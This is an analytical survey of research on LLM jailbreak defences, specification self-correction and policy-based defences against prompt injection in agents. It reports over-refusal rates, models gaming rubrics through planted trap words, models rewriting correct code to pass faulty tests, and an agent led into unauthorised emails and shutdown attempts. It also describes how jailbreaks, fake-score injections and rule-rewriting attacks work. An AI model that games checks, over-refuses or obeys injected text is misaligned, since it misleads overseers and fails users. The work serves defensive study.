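After the first round of this training, the models kept most of the safety improvement but answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. With the guideline in context, the 8B and 14B models had answered about 96% of these requests. After the fine-tuning, they answered 83% and 81%.

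Only the fine-tuned models faced adaptive attacks. Two automated searches, each allowed about 12 queries per harmful behaviour, succeeded between 54% and 84% of the time against the original models, and between 28% and 58% of the time after the first round of training. Wang and colleagues rightly say that their method doesn't make a model immune. Nobody has shown how well a guideline that is only placed in the context would withstand the same searches, and the comparison in the table above uses only fixed prompts.

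### A new system prompt for each request

A guideline for one style of attack may be useless against another. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (August 2026), Hu and Hooi assemble a different system prompt for each request. Their system stores short rules it has learned from earlier jailbreaks. Each rule has a label and describes a form of disguise, such as nested role-play.

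The model first labels the request as a known disguise, "other" or "benign", and the system retrieves up to two matching rules. In a separate call, the model reads the request and the rules and decides whether to allow the request, refuse it softly or refuse it outright. Before the model answers, the system builds instructions for it from that decision. For an outright refusal, these include the matched rule, the exact opening sentence of the refusal and a ban on giving operational details.

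From the labelling step onwards, the request can therefore affect which of the existing rules the model sees. An attacker wants the label "benign", because a request with that label triggers no rules. If such a request does produce a harmful answer, the system learns nothing from it, because it ignores "benign" requests when it looks for new lessons. By contrast, SGASA combines the request with the guideline only when the model answers, and with a self-reminder the request never affects which text surrounds it.

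In Hu and Hooi's tests, the labelling worked very well. CodeChameleon's encrypted coding tasks succeeded 57% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, and a fixed safety prompt made no difference. Their system reduced that rate to 1.4%, and it reduced the success rate of ReNeLLM's nested requests against the same model from 27% to about 1%. Both of the lower rates include the early attacks that got through before the system had learned any rules.

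However, the test was fairly easy for a system of this kind because Hu and Hooi ran one family of attacks at a time, so the system saw the same form of disguise repeatedly. They say the system also withstood an adaptive attack that combined several disguises to avoid triggering the rules, but they give no figures.

Hu and Hooi also say in their abstract that over-refusal doesn't increase as the store of rules grows, but their results contradict this. The system refused 3.6% of XSTest's harmless requests with an empty store and 9.6% once it had learned from all four families of attack. They blame the labelling call, which mislabelled phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks. They may be right, but a wrong label can cause a refusal only once the store contains a rule for it to trigger.

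In one experiment, they gave the models the matched rules only as reminders, without the decision to refuse. The models still complied with CodeChameleon attacks far more often than under the full system. So a relevant rule in the prompt may not be enough to make a model refuse, even when the system has chosen that rule for the request.

### Recalling rules that people wrote

In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, people write the safety rules and the model works out how they apply. Developers show the rules to a reasoning model (one that writes out a line of thought before it answers), have it reason about requests with the rules in view, and fine-tune it on that reasoning. The trained model then recalls the relevant rules without being shown them and discusses in its own words whether they allow an answer. Wang and colleagues say the method improves resistance to jailbreaks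 and reduces over-refusal.

People control the original rules, but the model restates them after reading the request. So although a user can't edit OpenAI's policy, a jailbreak might influence which part of the policy the model recalls, or how the model describes the request when it applies the rule.

Some later methods give the model less freedom at this point. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow a fixed sequence in which they summarise the intent of the request, check it against eight categories of harm, and then answer or refuse. They report attack success close to zero. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a defence with fixed steps often fails if the model misses the harmful intent at one of them. They also doubt that anyone knows in advance what good safety reasoning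 looks like, so they let a model develop its own.

Wu and colleagues wrote five safety rules based on OpenAI's specifications and added general rules about being helpful. They gave a reasoning model these rules, a request, and the start of its reasoning. This opening was often a passage that the same model had produced without the rules and that was leading towards a harmful answer. The model had to notice the problem and change course. If it failed, the researchers told it that the request was harmful and its reasoning might be flawed, then let it try again. They fine-tuned the original model on the successful attempts, used the improved model to produce better reasoning, and repeated the process. The flawed openings stayed in the training examples as context, but the model did not learn to produce them.

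After two rounds, the share of safe answers across six collections of jailbreaks rose from 21% to about 96% for Qwen3-14B, and from 22% to 94% for a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. Placing the rules in the prompt without training raised the share to about 84% for both models, so the written rules account for most of the improvement. Training helped most against CodeChameleon, where Qwen3-14B's share of safe answers was 50% with the rules in its prompt and 95% after training.

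The self-taught models also did slightly better than versions trained on reasoning from larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. This suggests that a model can learn to apply a rule without a stronger teacher, though these models still had human-written rules, a separate safety classifier to filter their attempts, and hints when they failed.

Over-refusal was fairly high, at 12% for the DeepSeek model and 14% for Qwen on two sets of harmless requests. Without the general rules about helpfulness, the rates would have been 16% and 19%, with almost no gain in safety. Models seem to learn to refuse too much when their rules are all prohibitions.

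STAR-S is also one of the few methods here tested on agents. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how safely models use tools, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 42% to 71%, although its training included only single exchanges with a user. The model still behaved unsafely in about a third of the cases that involved acting in an environment.

### Recognising harm and then complying

All these methods assume that a model that recognises a harmful request will act on that judgment. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often don't. The researchers gave several open reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and divided each line of reasoning into three parts: noticing a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. Llama Guard judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another model judged whether the reasoning explicitly identified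 the risk.

In most of the harmful answers, the model had identified the danger and then generated a justification for answering anyway. Mao and colleagues call this self-jailbreak. It accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in their main analysis and almost 94% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In their example, a model identifies a question about building a bomb as dangerous, then suggests that the user could be a student, and answers.

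This kind of charitable reinterpretation made up 37% to 41% of the self-jailbreaks, depending on the model. In the most common kind, at 57% to 59%, the model decided that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In the remaining few per cent, the model was confused by contradictory conditions in the prompt.

These proportions depend on how models interpreted other models' reasoning, and the boundaries between the parts are sometimes unclear. Two human experts checked 200 cases and found the division into parts correct more than 90% of the time, so the errors are probably too small to change the overall pattern. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from Qwen3-8B, which noted in its reasoning that someone could misuse a fictional dialogue in which a character persuades a teenager to take drugs, and then wrote the dialogue. After the first round of fine-tuning, the same model showed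 the opposite mismatch, reasoning that a harmless story was fine to write but refusing to write it.

Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, repairs the part of the reasoning that went wrong. They collected 15,000 harmful requests, had the model reason about each, and classified any self-jailbreak by type. In one version of the method, the model keeps its original recognition of the risk and rewrites the analysis and decision that followed. In the other, the model keeps all of its original reasoning and adds a passage that checks and corrects it. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected reasoning.

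The rewriting version cut the average attack success rate against Qwen3-32B across five tests from 40% to 6%, and lowered the model's average score on maths, science and coding problems by less than one percentage point. SafeKey, a rival method, cut attack success to about 10% but lowered the score on the same problems by almost 11 points. With the rewriting version, PAIR attacks still succeeded 17% of the time, down from 80%.

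For the self-checking version, it was important not to train the model on its original bad reasoning. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on that reasoning too, attack success on WildJailbreak was 22% instead of 8%. Their main results include no test of over-refusal, which is a serious gap because all the training requests were harmful.

These findings make the wording of a guideline more important, since the model can use any exception to justify a harmful answer. They also cast some doubt on SGASA's advice to base the rule on the user's intent, because a model reinterprets that intent when it decides that the user is probably a student. A guideline could state that neither a possible innocent motive nor a warning makes a harmful answer acceptable, but the model would still have to apply it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)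 reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model that quotes its guideline and appears to follow it may have reached its decision in some other way.

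## Letting a model correct the specification it was given

The methods above treat the request as the danger and assume that the instructions are sound. But a model that follows flawed instructions well will reproduce the flaw. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) lets the model rewrite the instructions. A specification here is any text that describes a good result to a model, such as a system prompt, a marking rubric, or the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work.

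### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the scorer wanted. It usually arises in training, which changes a model's weights to favour whatever earns reward. In-context reward hacking happens while the weights stay fixed, because the model picks up the flaw from the text in its context. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models that go wrong as they revise their work in response to vague or faulty feedback. Gallego uses it more broadly, to include a single answer that exploits a badly written rubric.

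*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview could start gaming their tasks just by reflecting on earlier attempts. Gallego uses nearly the same loop of attempt and reflection, but has the model find the flaw in the specification and remove it.

The method has four steps. If S̃ is the flawed specification and p is the model's distribution over possible texts, the model samples

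first answer: r ~ p(· | task, S̃)

critique: c ~ p(· | task, S̃, r)

new specification: S ~ p(· | task, S̃, r, c)

new answer: r′ ~ p(· | task, S)

The last step leaves out the old specification, so the flaw can reach the final answer only if the new specification still contains it. Four calls to the model are a lot for one answer, but Gallego suggests reusing the new specification for later tasks of the same type.

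In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 had to review the film *Zootopia* with a focus on its photography. The rubric rewarded extremely ornate prose. Gallego had added a few lines, disguised as internal scoring code, that gave full marks to any review containing the word "exorbitant". The model used the word, praising the "exorbitant fertility" of the film's images. After criticising its review against the rubric, it wrote a new rubric that still rewarded ornate prose but no longer mentioned the scoring code.

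The prompt also told the model to write whatever would score highest under the rubric. The model was therefore arguably following instructions when it used the word, and "hacking" is a harsh term for that.

### What the tests found

Gallego ran 48 writing tasks on each of five models and counted how many answers contained the trap word.

| Model | Trap word in first answer | After the rewrite | Told not to reward hack, no rewrite | Answers with near-perfect quality, first → final |
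|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 0% | 35% | 73% → 75% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 0% | 62% | 58% → 67% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 8% | 46% | 44% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 8% | 19% | 57% → 68% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 0% | 50% | 24% → 24% |

On average the rate fell from 59% to about 3%, whereas simply telling the models not to reward hack left it at 42%. Gallego's summary says that the models initially gamed 50 to 70% of cases and that this fell by over 90%. That is fair for the averages, but Gemini started well below that range.

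Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of each answer against the original rubric without the trap. The paper calls the result a mean score, but Gallego explains in the notes to the code, *Specification Self-Correction (SSC)*, that it is the share of answers that scored above 99 out of 100. By this measure, quality held steady or improved. Any improvement may come from a clearer rubric rather than from removing the trap, since the models rewrote the whole document.

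The coding tests used a modified version of the game *Pokémon Red*, written in Game Boy assembly language. Gallego planted a note in the agent's instruction file about an internal benchmark, which supposedly measured whether the agent ended every text with a question to the user or, in some versions, with two exclamation marks. OpenAI's o3 acted on the note in 63% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 75%. After the models rewrote the file, neither did so in any task, and both still completed all the tasks. But each model was tested on only eight tasks. A model with a 31% chance of acting on the note in each task would still avoid doing so in all eight about one time in twenty.

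Gallego also suggests that more capable models game a specification more but correct it better. The writing results don't support this. Mistral Small, a fairly small model, never used the trap word after its rewrite, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed the rubric least and had the smallest proportional improvement.

### Why the trap disappeared

Gallego argues that the model discovers the flaw by exploiting it and then explaining what it did. One of the coding examples fits this reasonably well. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the game's description of a dragon and ended it with two exclamation marks. In its critique it then wrote that the user hadn't asked for them and that it had fallen into a trap. (It also wrote that the planted note had warned against the exclamation marks, which was untrue.)

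In the writing experiment, a model might have left out the fake scoring code just to keep it confidential, without recognising it as a flaw. The code was labelled as internal and not for release, and the rewriting prompt asked for a rubric "for further usage with other LLMs". The planted coding notes also carried a privacy warning, though the prompt in that experiment only asked for an improved file.

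Mistral Small's results also fit Gallego's explanation poorly. The model didn't use the trap word in 43% of its first answers, so it had no exploit to learn from in those runs, yet none of its final answers used the word. The obvious check is to ask for a rewrite without the first answer and the critique, but Gallego doesn't report doing this.

### Loopholes and unusual instructions

Gallego tested the method only on specifications with a planted flaw, so the results don't show how often it would delete a line that the specification's writer meant to include.

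The models did mostly keep the strange demands in the four rubrics, such as Dadaist fragments and occult readings of camerawork. But the strangeness ran through each rubric and was plainly its purpose, whereas the trap was an isolated passage unrelated to the rest. A legitimate instruction can also look out of place. A publisher of children's quizzes might want every text to end with a question, and a model that had learned to see such a line as a loophole would delete it.

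Gallego's theoretical argument doesn't remove this problem. It holds that the rewrite should increase the mutual information between the specification and the user's true intent U, meaning how much the first reveals about the second. But the model produces its answer and critique from the task and the old specification alone, so they can't contain any new evidence about what the user wanted. Whatever the model writes,

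I(S; U) ≤ I(task, S̃; U)

The loop can still improve the specification by applying the model's knowledge of what people usually want, but that knowledge is least reliable when someone wants something unusual.

Later work on rubrics for training and judging models adds outside tests, which have the same difficulty. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), one model call writes a useless answer that meets as many criteria as possible, and another writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A criterion is kept only if the honest answer scores higher on it. This test would catch Gallego's trap word, but it would also remove the quiz publisher's rule, because an honest writer who hadn't seen the rule would have no reason to end with a question. *CARE* (2026) instructs its model to block a loophole without penalising legitimate answers. This is the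 right aim, but the model still needs to know which answers are legitimate.

The closest test on sound rules is by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude and had a small model rewrite the five that caused the most disagreement. A larger model judged real conversations under the original and rewritten principles, using 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law. The rewrites removed most of the disagreement between these methods. For a rule about torture and cruelty, the disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

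That rule originally required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the new version only required it not to promote or condone it. The new version is easier to apply partly because it demands less, and an answer that never mentions torture now clearly passes. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. In one version of their method they also rewarded small edits, but the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule.

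Research on code gives another reason to expect false alarms. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models told to explain and fix a program tended to assume that correct programs had defects, and then made harmful changes. Removing the requirement to fix the program reduced the problem. Gallego's procedure has a similar requirement, since the model is always asked for a new specification and is never first asked whether the old one needs changing.

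### Who may amend a specification

The film rubrics had one author and low stakes, but a deployed assistant usually works under instructions from several parties. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which each instruction has a level of authority. Users can override defaults such as tone, but neither users nor developers who build on the model can override its hard rules. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves it.

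Gallego's method treats the specification as one block of text and lets the model rewrite all of it. No experiment has tested the method on a specification with several owners, but it could let one owner change another's rules. Suppose Alice's company forbids outside addresses in private channels, and Alice asks the assistant to add an outside address to one. The assistant refuses, then critiques its answer as unhelpful because the rule is oddly rigid. If the assistant then rewrites the rule, Alice has changed company policy without the authority to do so. A user could deliberately jailbreak the assistant this way by complaining about a rule.

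A model may also call a rule flawed because the rule conflicts with its other goals. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that when a user's request conflicted with a model's system instructions, models exploited ambiguity in the request to favour the system instructions. Models might be just as selective about which rules they call flawed.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent cannot tell what a user wrote in its instruction file from what a third-party add-on inserted, so the model has to judge each line by its content alone. Gallego's planted notes are an example of this kind of tampering, and removing them is a real benefit. But a careful attacker could write something more plausible than a note about a secret benchmark for exclamation marks.

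*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how someone who did not own an agent persuaded it to help write a set of rules, called a "constitution". The rules were in an online file that this person could edit, and the agent's memory linked to that file. By changing the file, this person got the agent to try to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. The agent also shared the constitution with other agents.

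### Persuading the model that a sound rule is faulty

An attacker doesn't need access to the specification file if the model will edit it for them. Gallego's rewriting step reads the task, the answer and the critique. For an agent, all three may contain text from emails or web pages, which an attacker could use to argue that a good rule is out of date. Gallego didn't test this.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It studied prompt optimisers, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt to improve the scores of the resulting answers. GPT-4.1 both answered requests and rewrote the prompt, starting from a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. It worked through 50 rounds of harmful requests from HarmBench while a separate model scored its answers for helpfulness.

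Harmful requests alone did no damage, and the optimiser made its prompt more cautious in response. The researchers then added fake scores to the text of the requests to make harmful answers look highly rated. Attack success rose from 7% to a peak of 30%, and one of the rewritten prompts included an instruction to minimise refusals. When they replaced the real helpfulness scores with scores for harmfulness, the peak was 54%. Clearly marking where each request began and ended reduced the peak for the fake-score attack to 15%.

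These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they take the worst of 50 rounds, and the original prompt contained no safety rule for the attacker to remove. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write itself worse instructions when an attacker's text passes for feedback. In Gallego's method the critique serves as the feedback, so an attacker would try to influence the critique.

Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when the feedback came from faulty software tests. In their example, a model wrote a correct program, saw it fail a test whose expected result was wrong, and changed the program to pass it. The new version failed most of the valid tests. Both open and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way.

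### Taking effect or only proposing

In Gallego's design the rewrite takes effect at once, and reusing it would carry any mistake into later tasks. Applying the rewrite immediately is reasonable for a film rubric, where the worst outcome is a bad review. But when a rule protects someone other than the person making the request, a rewrite should only be a proposal. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes this approach, in which a model can edit its rule files but the edit doesn't take effect until a human accepts it.

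Waiting for approval can delay legitimate access. If Dora turns out to be a contractor with an outside address, the company's rule keeps her out of the private channel until an administrator reads the assistant's proposal. But if the assistant could change the rule itself, someone might get the outsider in just by writing in an email that the rule is obsolete.

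## Access rules written from the user's request alone: Conseca and its successors

Tsai and Bagdasarian built Conseca, short for "contextual agent security". For each task, a language model writes an access policy from the user's request and a small amount of information that outsiders supposedly can't alter. This model never reads the user's emails, so an email can't persuade it that a rule is obsolete. Program code then checks every action against the policy.

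### How Conseca works

Conseca treats an agent as a planner, usually a language model, that proposes actions and an executor that carries them out. It adds a policy generator and a policy enforcer. The generator receives each user request along with the documentation for the agent's tools, a few example policies, and the trusted context. It never receives the contents of emails, files or web pages, so a prompt injection in them can't reach it. The injection can still mislead the planner, which has to read them to do the task.

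The developer decides what counts as trusted context. In the prototype, it was the user's name, the date and time, the user's email addresses and email categories, and the names of files and folders. More context allows a tighter policy, but an attacker may be able to influence some of it. For example, a saved attachment can keep the name its sender gave it, so the generator would read a name chosen by an outsider.

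The policy has three entries for each tool call: whether the agent may ever make the call during this task, a condition on the call's arguments, and a rationale in plain English. The prototype's conditions were regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to add the new colleague to the work chat and mentions that Bob's email has the details. If the trusted context includes Bob's address, the company's email domain and the list of channels, the generator might write this:

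| Tool call | Allowed? | Condition | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Sender is Bob | The details are in Bob's email |
| Invite to chat | Yes | Address ends in the company's domain | A new colleague should have a company address |
| Add to channel | Yes | Same condition on the address, and the channel is on the list | The user wants the colleague in existing channels |
| Send email | No | None | The task doesn't involve sending email |
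| Remove from chat | No | None | Nobody is leaving |

The assistant opens Bob's email and proposes to invite Dora at her company address. The enforcer finds the row for invitations, checks that the call is allowed, and compares the address with the pattern. The address matches, so the executor sends the invitation.

Suppose the outsider's instruction reaches the assistant anyway, perhaps because Bob quoted the outsider's message below his own. The planner follows it and proposes adding an outside address to a private channel. The address doesn't match the pattern, so the enforcer blocks the call and returns the rationale, which the software adds to the planner's prompt. The planner can then go back to adding Dora. If it keeps proposing forbidden actions, the prototype stops after ten failures.

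People can also check the rationales. A developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the task starts, or keep a log for a later audit.

### What the guarantee covers

Tsai and Bagdasarian guarantee that no external tool action executes outside the current task's policy. In symbols, if G is the generator, u the request and k the trusted context, then

P = G(u, k), and action a runs only if P(a) = allow

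The text of the outsider's email is not used in this process, so its wording cannot change the policy or the verdict on any particular action. This guarantee assumes that the user's request and the trusted context are honest, that the generator and the enforcement code work properly, and that the developer has connected them to the agent correctly.

The policy may still be a poor one, and Tsai and Bagdasarian admit two limits. The generator may misjudge what the user wants, what is socially appropriate or what the task requires. It also has too little context to predict actions that depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. Their example is a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

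The Conseca paper's sample policies have both problems. One policy is for a user who wants to answer urgent work emails. According to its rationale, the recipient must be on the work email list, but the condition only requires the address to contain the company's domain. It therefore accepts any address at the company, and even an outside address that contains the same characters. Conseca relies on experts to notice when a rationale and its condition disagree.

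The other sample policy comes from Tsai and Bagdasarian's conference talk. The user asks the agent to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The generator has no information about who is on call, so it allows forwarding to anyone at the company, as long as the subject contains "urgent". An attacker with a company account could exploit this by asking for the emails to go to that account.

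Conseca also checks each action without considering earlier steps. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email may be harmless while flooding an inbox is not.

### The prototype's results

The prototype used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to plan tasks and to write policies. It ran on a Linux machine that the researchers had filled with ten users' files and mailboxes. The 20 tasks included removing duplicate files, checking logs for personal information and summarising important emails.

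Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14 tasks without any policy and 12 with Conseca. It completed about as many under the fixed rule that forbade only deletion as with Conseca, but that rule blocked no attacks. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that Conseca's policies sometimes denied steps the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary to it, and that their basic agent couldn't find another way.

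The average doesn't show how poorly the agent did with Conseca on the tasks that matter most for prompt injection. Four of the 20 tasks clearly depended on reading the user's email. The agent usually finished two of these without a policy and none with Conseca. Nearly all the work it completed with Conseca therefore involved no email from outsiders.

To test security, the researchers planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded emails even when the user had only asked it to categorise them. Conseca denied the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Allowing it there was reasonable because the user had asked for it, but an attacker could exploit such a request.

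This test used a single planted email, not an adaptive attack, so it shows that the design can work but not how often the generator writes a policy that an attacker could exploit. Later designs try to reduce that risk by giving the model less to decide.

### Templates for common tasks

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSentry, a defence for agents that operate phone apps. (A different defence from 2026 has the same name.) AgentSentry turns the user's command into a structured description of the task, then builds the policy from security templates that people have written in advance. A request to register for an app therefore always produces the permissions in the registration template.

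Each rule has the form

(agent, resource, operation, context) → allow or deny

The resource can be as narrow as emails from one sender, and the context limits the rule to one task and its lifetime. AgentSentry denies any action that no rule explicitly allows and revokes all permissions when the task ends.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated AgentSentry on an Android emulator. A user asked the agent to register for an app, which required finding a verification code in an email. The email also contained an instruction to send private messages to an attacker, and the agent obeyed it when running without AgentSentry. AgentSentry allowed the agent to read emails from the app's domain but not to send any, so the agent completed the registration and the attack failed.

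A template is much easier to review than a policy a model has just written, but someone has to write a template for every kind of task. The demonstration was an easy case because registration never requires sending email. If the user had asked the agent to register and then forward the confirmation to a friend, the template would have had to allow sending, and its safety would have depended on how it restricted the recipient. Cai and colleagues ran no benchmark, so nobody knows how often AgentSentry picks the wrong template or how many ordinary tasks fit none of them.

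### Checking where a value came from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROPE* that Conseca's patterns may match both a legitimate value and an injected one. In Alice's case, the pattern for company addresses would accept Dora, but also a dishonest employee who planted an instruction to add them to a private channel. Their system, Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, checks where a value came from instead of what it looks like.

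It starts with a table that lists every tool that can change something and the arguments an attacker could use to do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these sensitive arguments has a default rule. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the table for each test environment from the tool descriptions. The researchers reviewed it and then kept it fixed.

For each task a language model called the router reads the request, the table and trusted facts about the user's account. It doesn't write a policy from scratch. It lists the sources that the user has named and may replace a default with another rule from a short menu:

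| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| PROMPT | Those in the user's request or the user's own account identity |
| SOURCED | Those, plus values from a source the user named |
| RECORD | Those under PROMPT, plus values in the user's own records, such as past orders |
| CONST or ONEOF | Only the value or values that the router fixes from the request |
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router fixes the target that the user named |
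| DEST | Any file path outside the places that hold passwords and system files |
| FREE | Anything |

While the agent works, ordinary code labels each piece of text it reads with its origin, using evidence such as an email's verified sender. A claim in the email's body about who wrote it counts for nothing. For the first three rules in the table, the code accepts a value v at step t only if

v occurs whole in some text c that the agent has read from an accepted source

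The user's request and identity count as trusted text from the start. A web address must appear in trusted text as a complete address, so an attacker can't get one accepted because it forms part of a longer, trusted address.

In the chat example, the invitee's default rule is SOURCED. Alice named Bob, so the router lists Bob's address as a source. Once the assistant has read Bob's email, the code accepts Dora's address, even if she is a contractor with an outside address. It refuses the dishonest employee's address, which appears only in the employee's own message. The rule never changes during the task, but the set of values it accepts can grow, so ROPE can handle some tasks whose details Conseca's generator couldn't have known.

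The table can still leave things out. For AgentDojo's Slack environment, it covers the person the agent adds to a channel but not which channel, so a planted instruction might still get Dora added to the wrong channel.

### ROPE under attack

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on three of AgentDojo's environments and on AgentDyn, a newer collection of 60 tasks that are more open-ended and involve GitHub, shopping and daily life. They ran the adaptive attacks with AutoDojo, which some of them had built earlier. It rewrites each injection over six rounds while the defence is running and keeps the version that works best.

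On AgentDyn, these attacks succeeded 37% to 53% of the time against three undefended models, and at most 0.2% with ROPE. On AgentDojo, they succeeded 2.8% to 5.0% of the time with ROPE, almost the same as the 3.7% to 4.6% for fixed attacks.

This is good evidence that rewording an injection doesn't help, as expected, because the code never interprets the untrusted text. Ma and colleagues also prove this, under assumptions about the platform. It is weaker evidence that ROPE would stop a determined attacker. AutoDojo was less successful than the fixed attack against all three undefended models on AgentDyn. It also changed only the wording and kept the benchmark's goals, whereas an attacker who understood ROPE would look for a harmful goal that the rules allow.

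Some of the fixed attacks had such goals. Out of roughly 3,400 cases, 51 succeeded:

- In 23 cases the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. ROPE checks only tool calls.
- In 21 cases the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. A user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the article got the agent to send that colleague a phishing link as well.
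- In the remaining 7 cases the user had left a sensitive value entirely to content that an attacker could write.

ROPE also prevents some legitimate work. With no attack present, agents on AgentDyn completed between 59% and 84% as many tasks with ROPE as without it, depending on the model.

Security depends heavily on the router's quality. Ma and colleagues' router, Claude Opus 4.8, loosened only 2 default rules across the 60 tasks. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, the router loosened 67, and attack success against a GPT-4o-mini agent rose from 0.3% to 5.8%.

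They then tried ignoring every choice that made a rule looser than its default. This reduced attack success to zero for all four routers they tested. With Opus as the router, the agent completed 37% of the tasks, the same share as when the router could loosen rules. With the three cheaper routers, it completed only 15% to 18%, compared with 25% on the default rules with no router, so a weak router that can only tighten rules seems to be worse than none.

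### Enforcing the policy while the model writes

In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) apply the policy before the agent has finished proposing an action. Their method, CoDA, is for diffusion language models, which start with blanks or random tokens and refine a whole passage over many steps rather than adding one token after another.

At each step, CoDA looks for tool names and sensitive arguments in the current draft and rules out tokens that would make them violate the policy. If the draft sends a report to Eve and the policy allows only Alice, the model has to fill in that field again with Alice as the only option, and can then adapt the rest of the text. In the Slack tests, the agent completed 67% of tasks under attack when the software enforced the policy at every step, and 35% when it enforced the same policy only at the last step.

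The model that chooses the policy is even more restricted than ROPE's router. It receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and definitions of the available constraints, and selects which constraints to switch on and which tools to allow. It can't write any permitted values, because code extracts these from the request or, in some environments, from approved tool results.

Cardei and colleagues compared policies chosen by three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5) with policies that people had checked and revised over several rounds. An adaptive attacker could try up to 100 versions of each injection, using another model's criticism of each failure to improve the next. The table gives the results for agents running on DiffusionGemma, the stronger of the two diffusion models in the main tests.

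| Environment | Attack success: no policy | Human-checked policy | Model-selected policy | Tasks completed under attack: no policy | Human-checked policy | Model-selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 67% | 48–52% |
| Workspace | 29% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 52% | 46–54% |
| Travel | 74% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 69% | 60–66% |
| Banking | 78% | 0% | 9–12.5% | 54% | 44% | 51–55% |

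The attacker therefore breached the model-selected policies in about 10% of Banking scenarios and in none of the others. For LLaDA-2 Mini, a weaker diffusion model, the Banking breach rate was again around 10%, but two of the three selectors also had a breach rate of 3.7% on Slack. That is only one breach per selector, because the researchers used a quarter of the scenarios.

The Banking breaches probably occurred because CoDA stops constraining arguments in that environment when the request doesn't contain the value it needs. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that is in a file, the request has no account number for the code to extract, so if the policy allows payments, the agent can pay anyone. In the Travel and Workspace environments, CoDA instead withholds the tool until it finds an authorised value.

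The human-checked policies stopped these attacks, but the agent completed about 44% of Banking tasks under them, compared with 51% to 55% under the model-selected policies. The reviewers probably achieved some of the extra security by blocking payments that users wanted. They had also refined their policies using test runs during development, and Cardei and colleagues rightly present the results as an upper bound that a company could not expect to reach for every new request.

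Conseca's policy generator doesn't read untrusted content, and ordinary code enforces the policy. Cardei and colleagues mistakenly cite it as an example of a design in which a model writes and enforces the policy at run time and so remains exposed to the injection. Their own design is like Conseca on this point.

### What isolation leaves open

All these designs fix the rules of a task before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written, so an outsider can't argue for a looser rule. But the outsider can still influence the agent, and the attack succeeds if the agent proposes any action in

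(actions the policy allows) ∩ (actions that would harm the user)

Isolation stops the attacker from enlarging the first set. It doesn't make the overlap empty.

Part of the overlap comes from policies that are too broad, such as permission to forward vulnerability reports to the whole company. Better generators and audited defaults like ROPE's can reduce this. But even a policy that names exactly the right tool and recipient leaves some room for harm, because an agent allowed to write to a colleague can write something damaging. A rule about the message's content would have to judge its meaning, which usually requires a model to read text the attacker may have influenced.

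Like any rule derived from the request, these policies don't protect against a malicious user. If Alice asks the assistant to add an outsider to a private channel, Conseca's generator may well write a policy that permits it, because the task requires it. ROPE's audited defaults wouldn't stop her either, because the rule for invitations accepts any address that appears in the user's request. The company would need a separate rule that Alice's request can't override. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written ones where the stakes are high.

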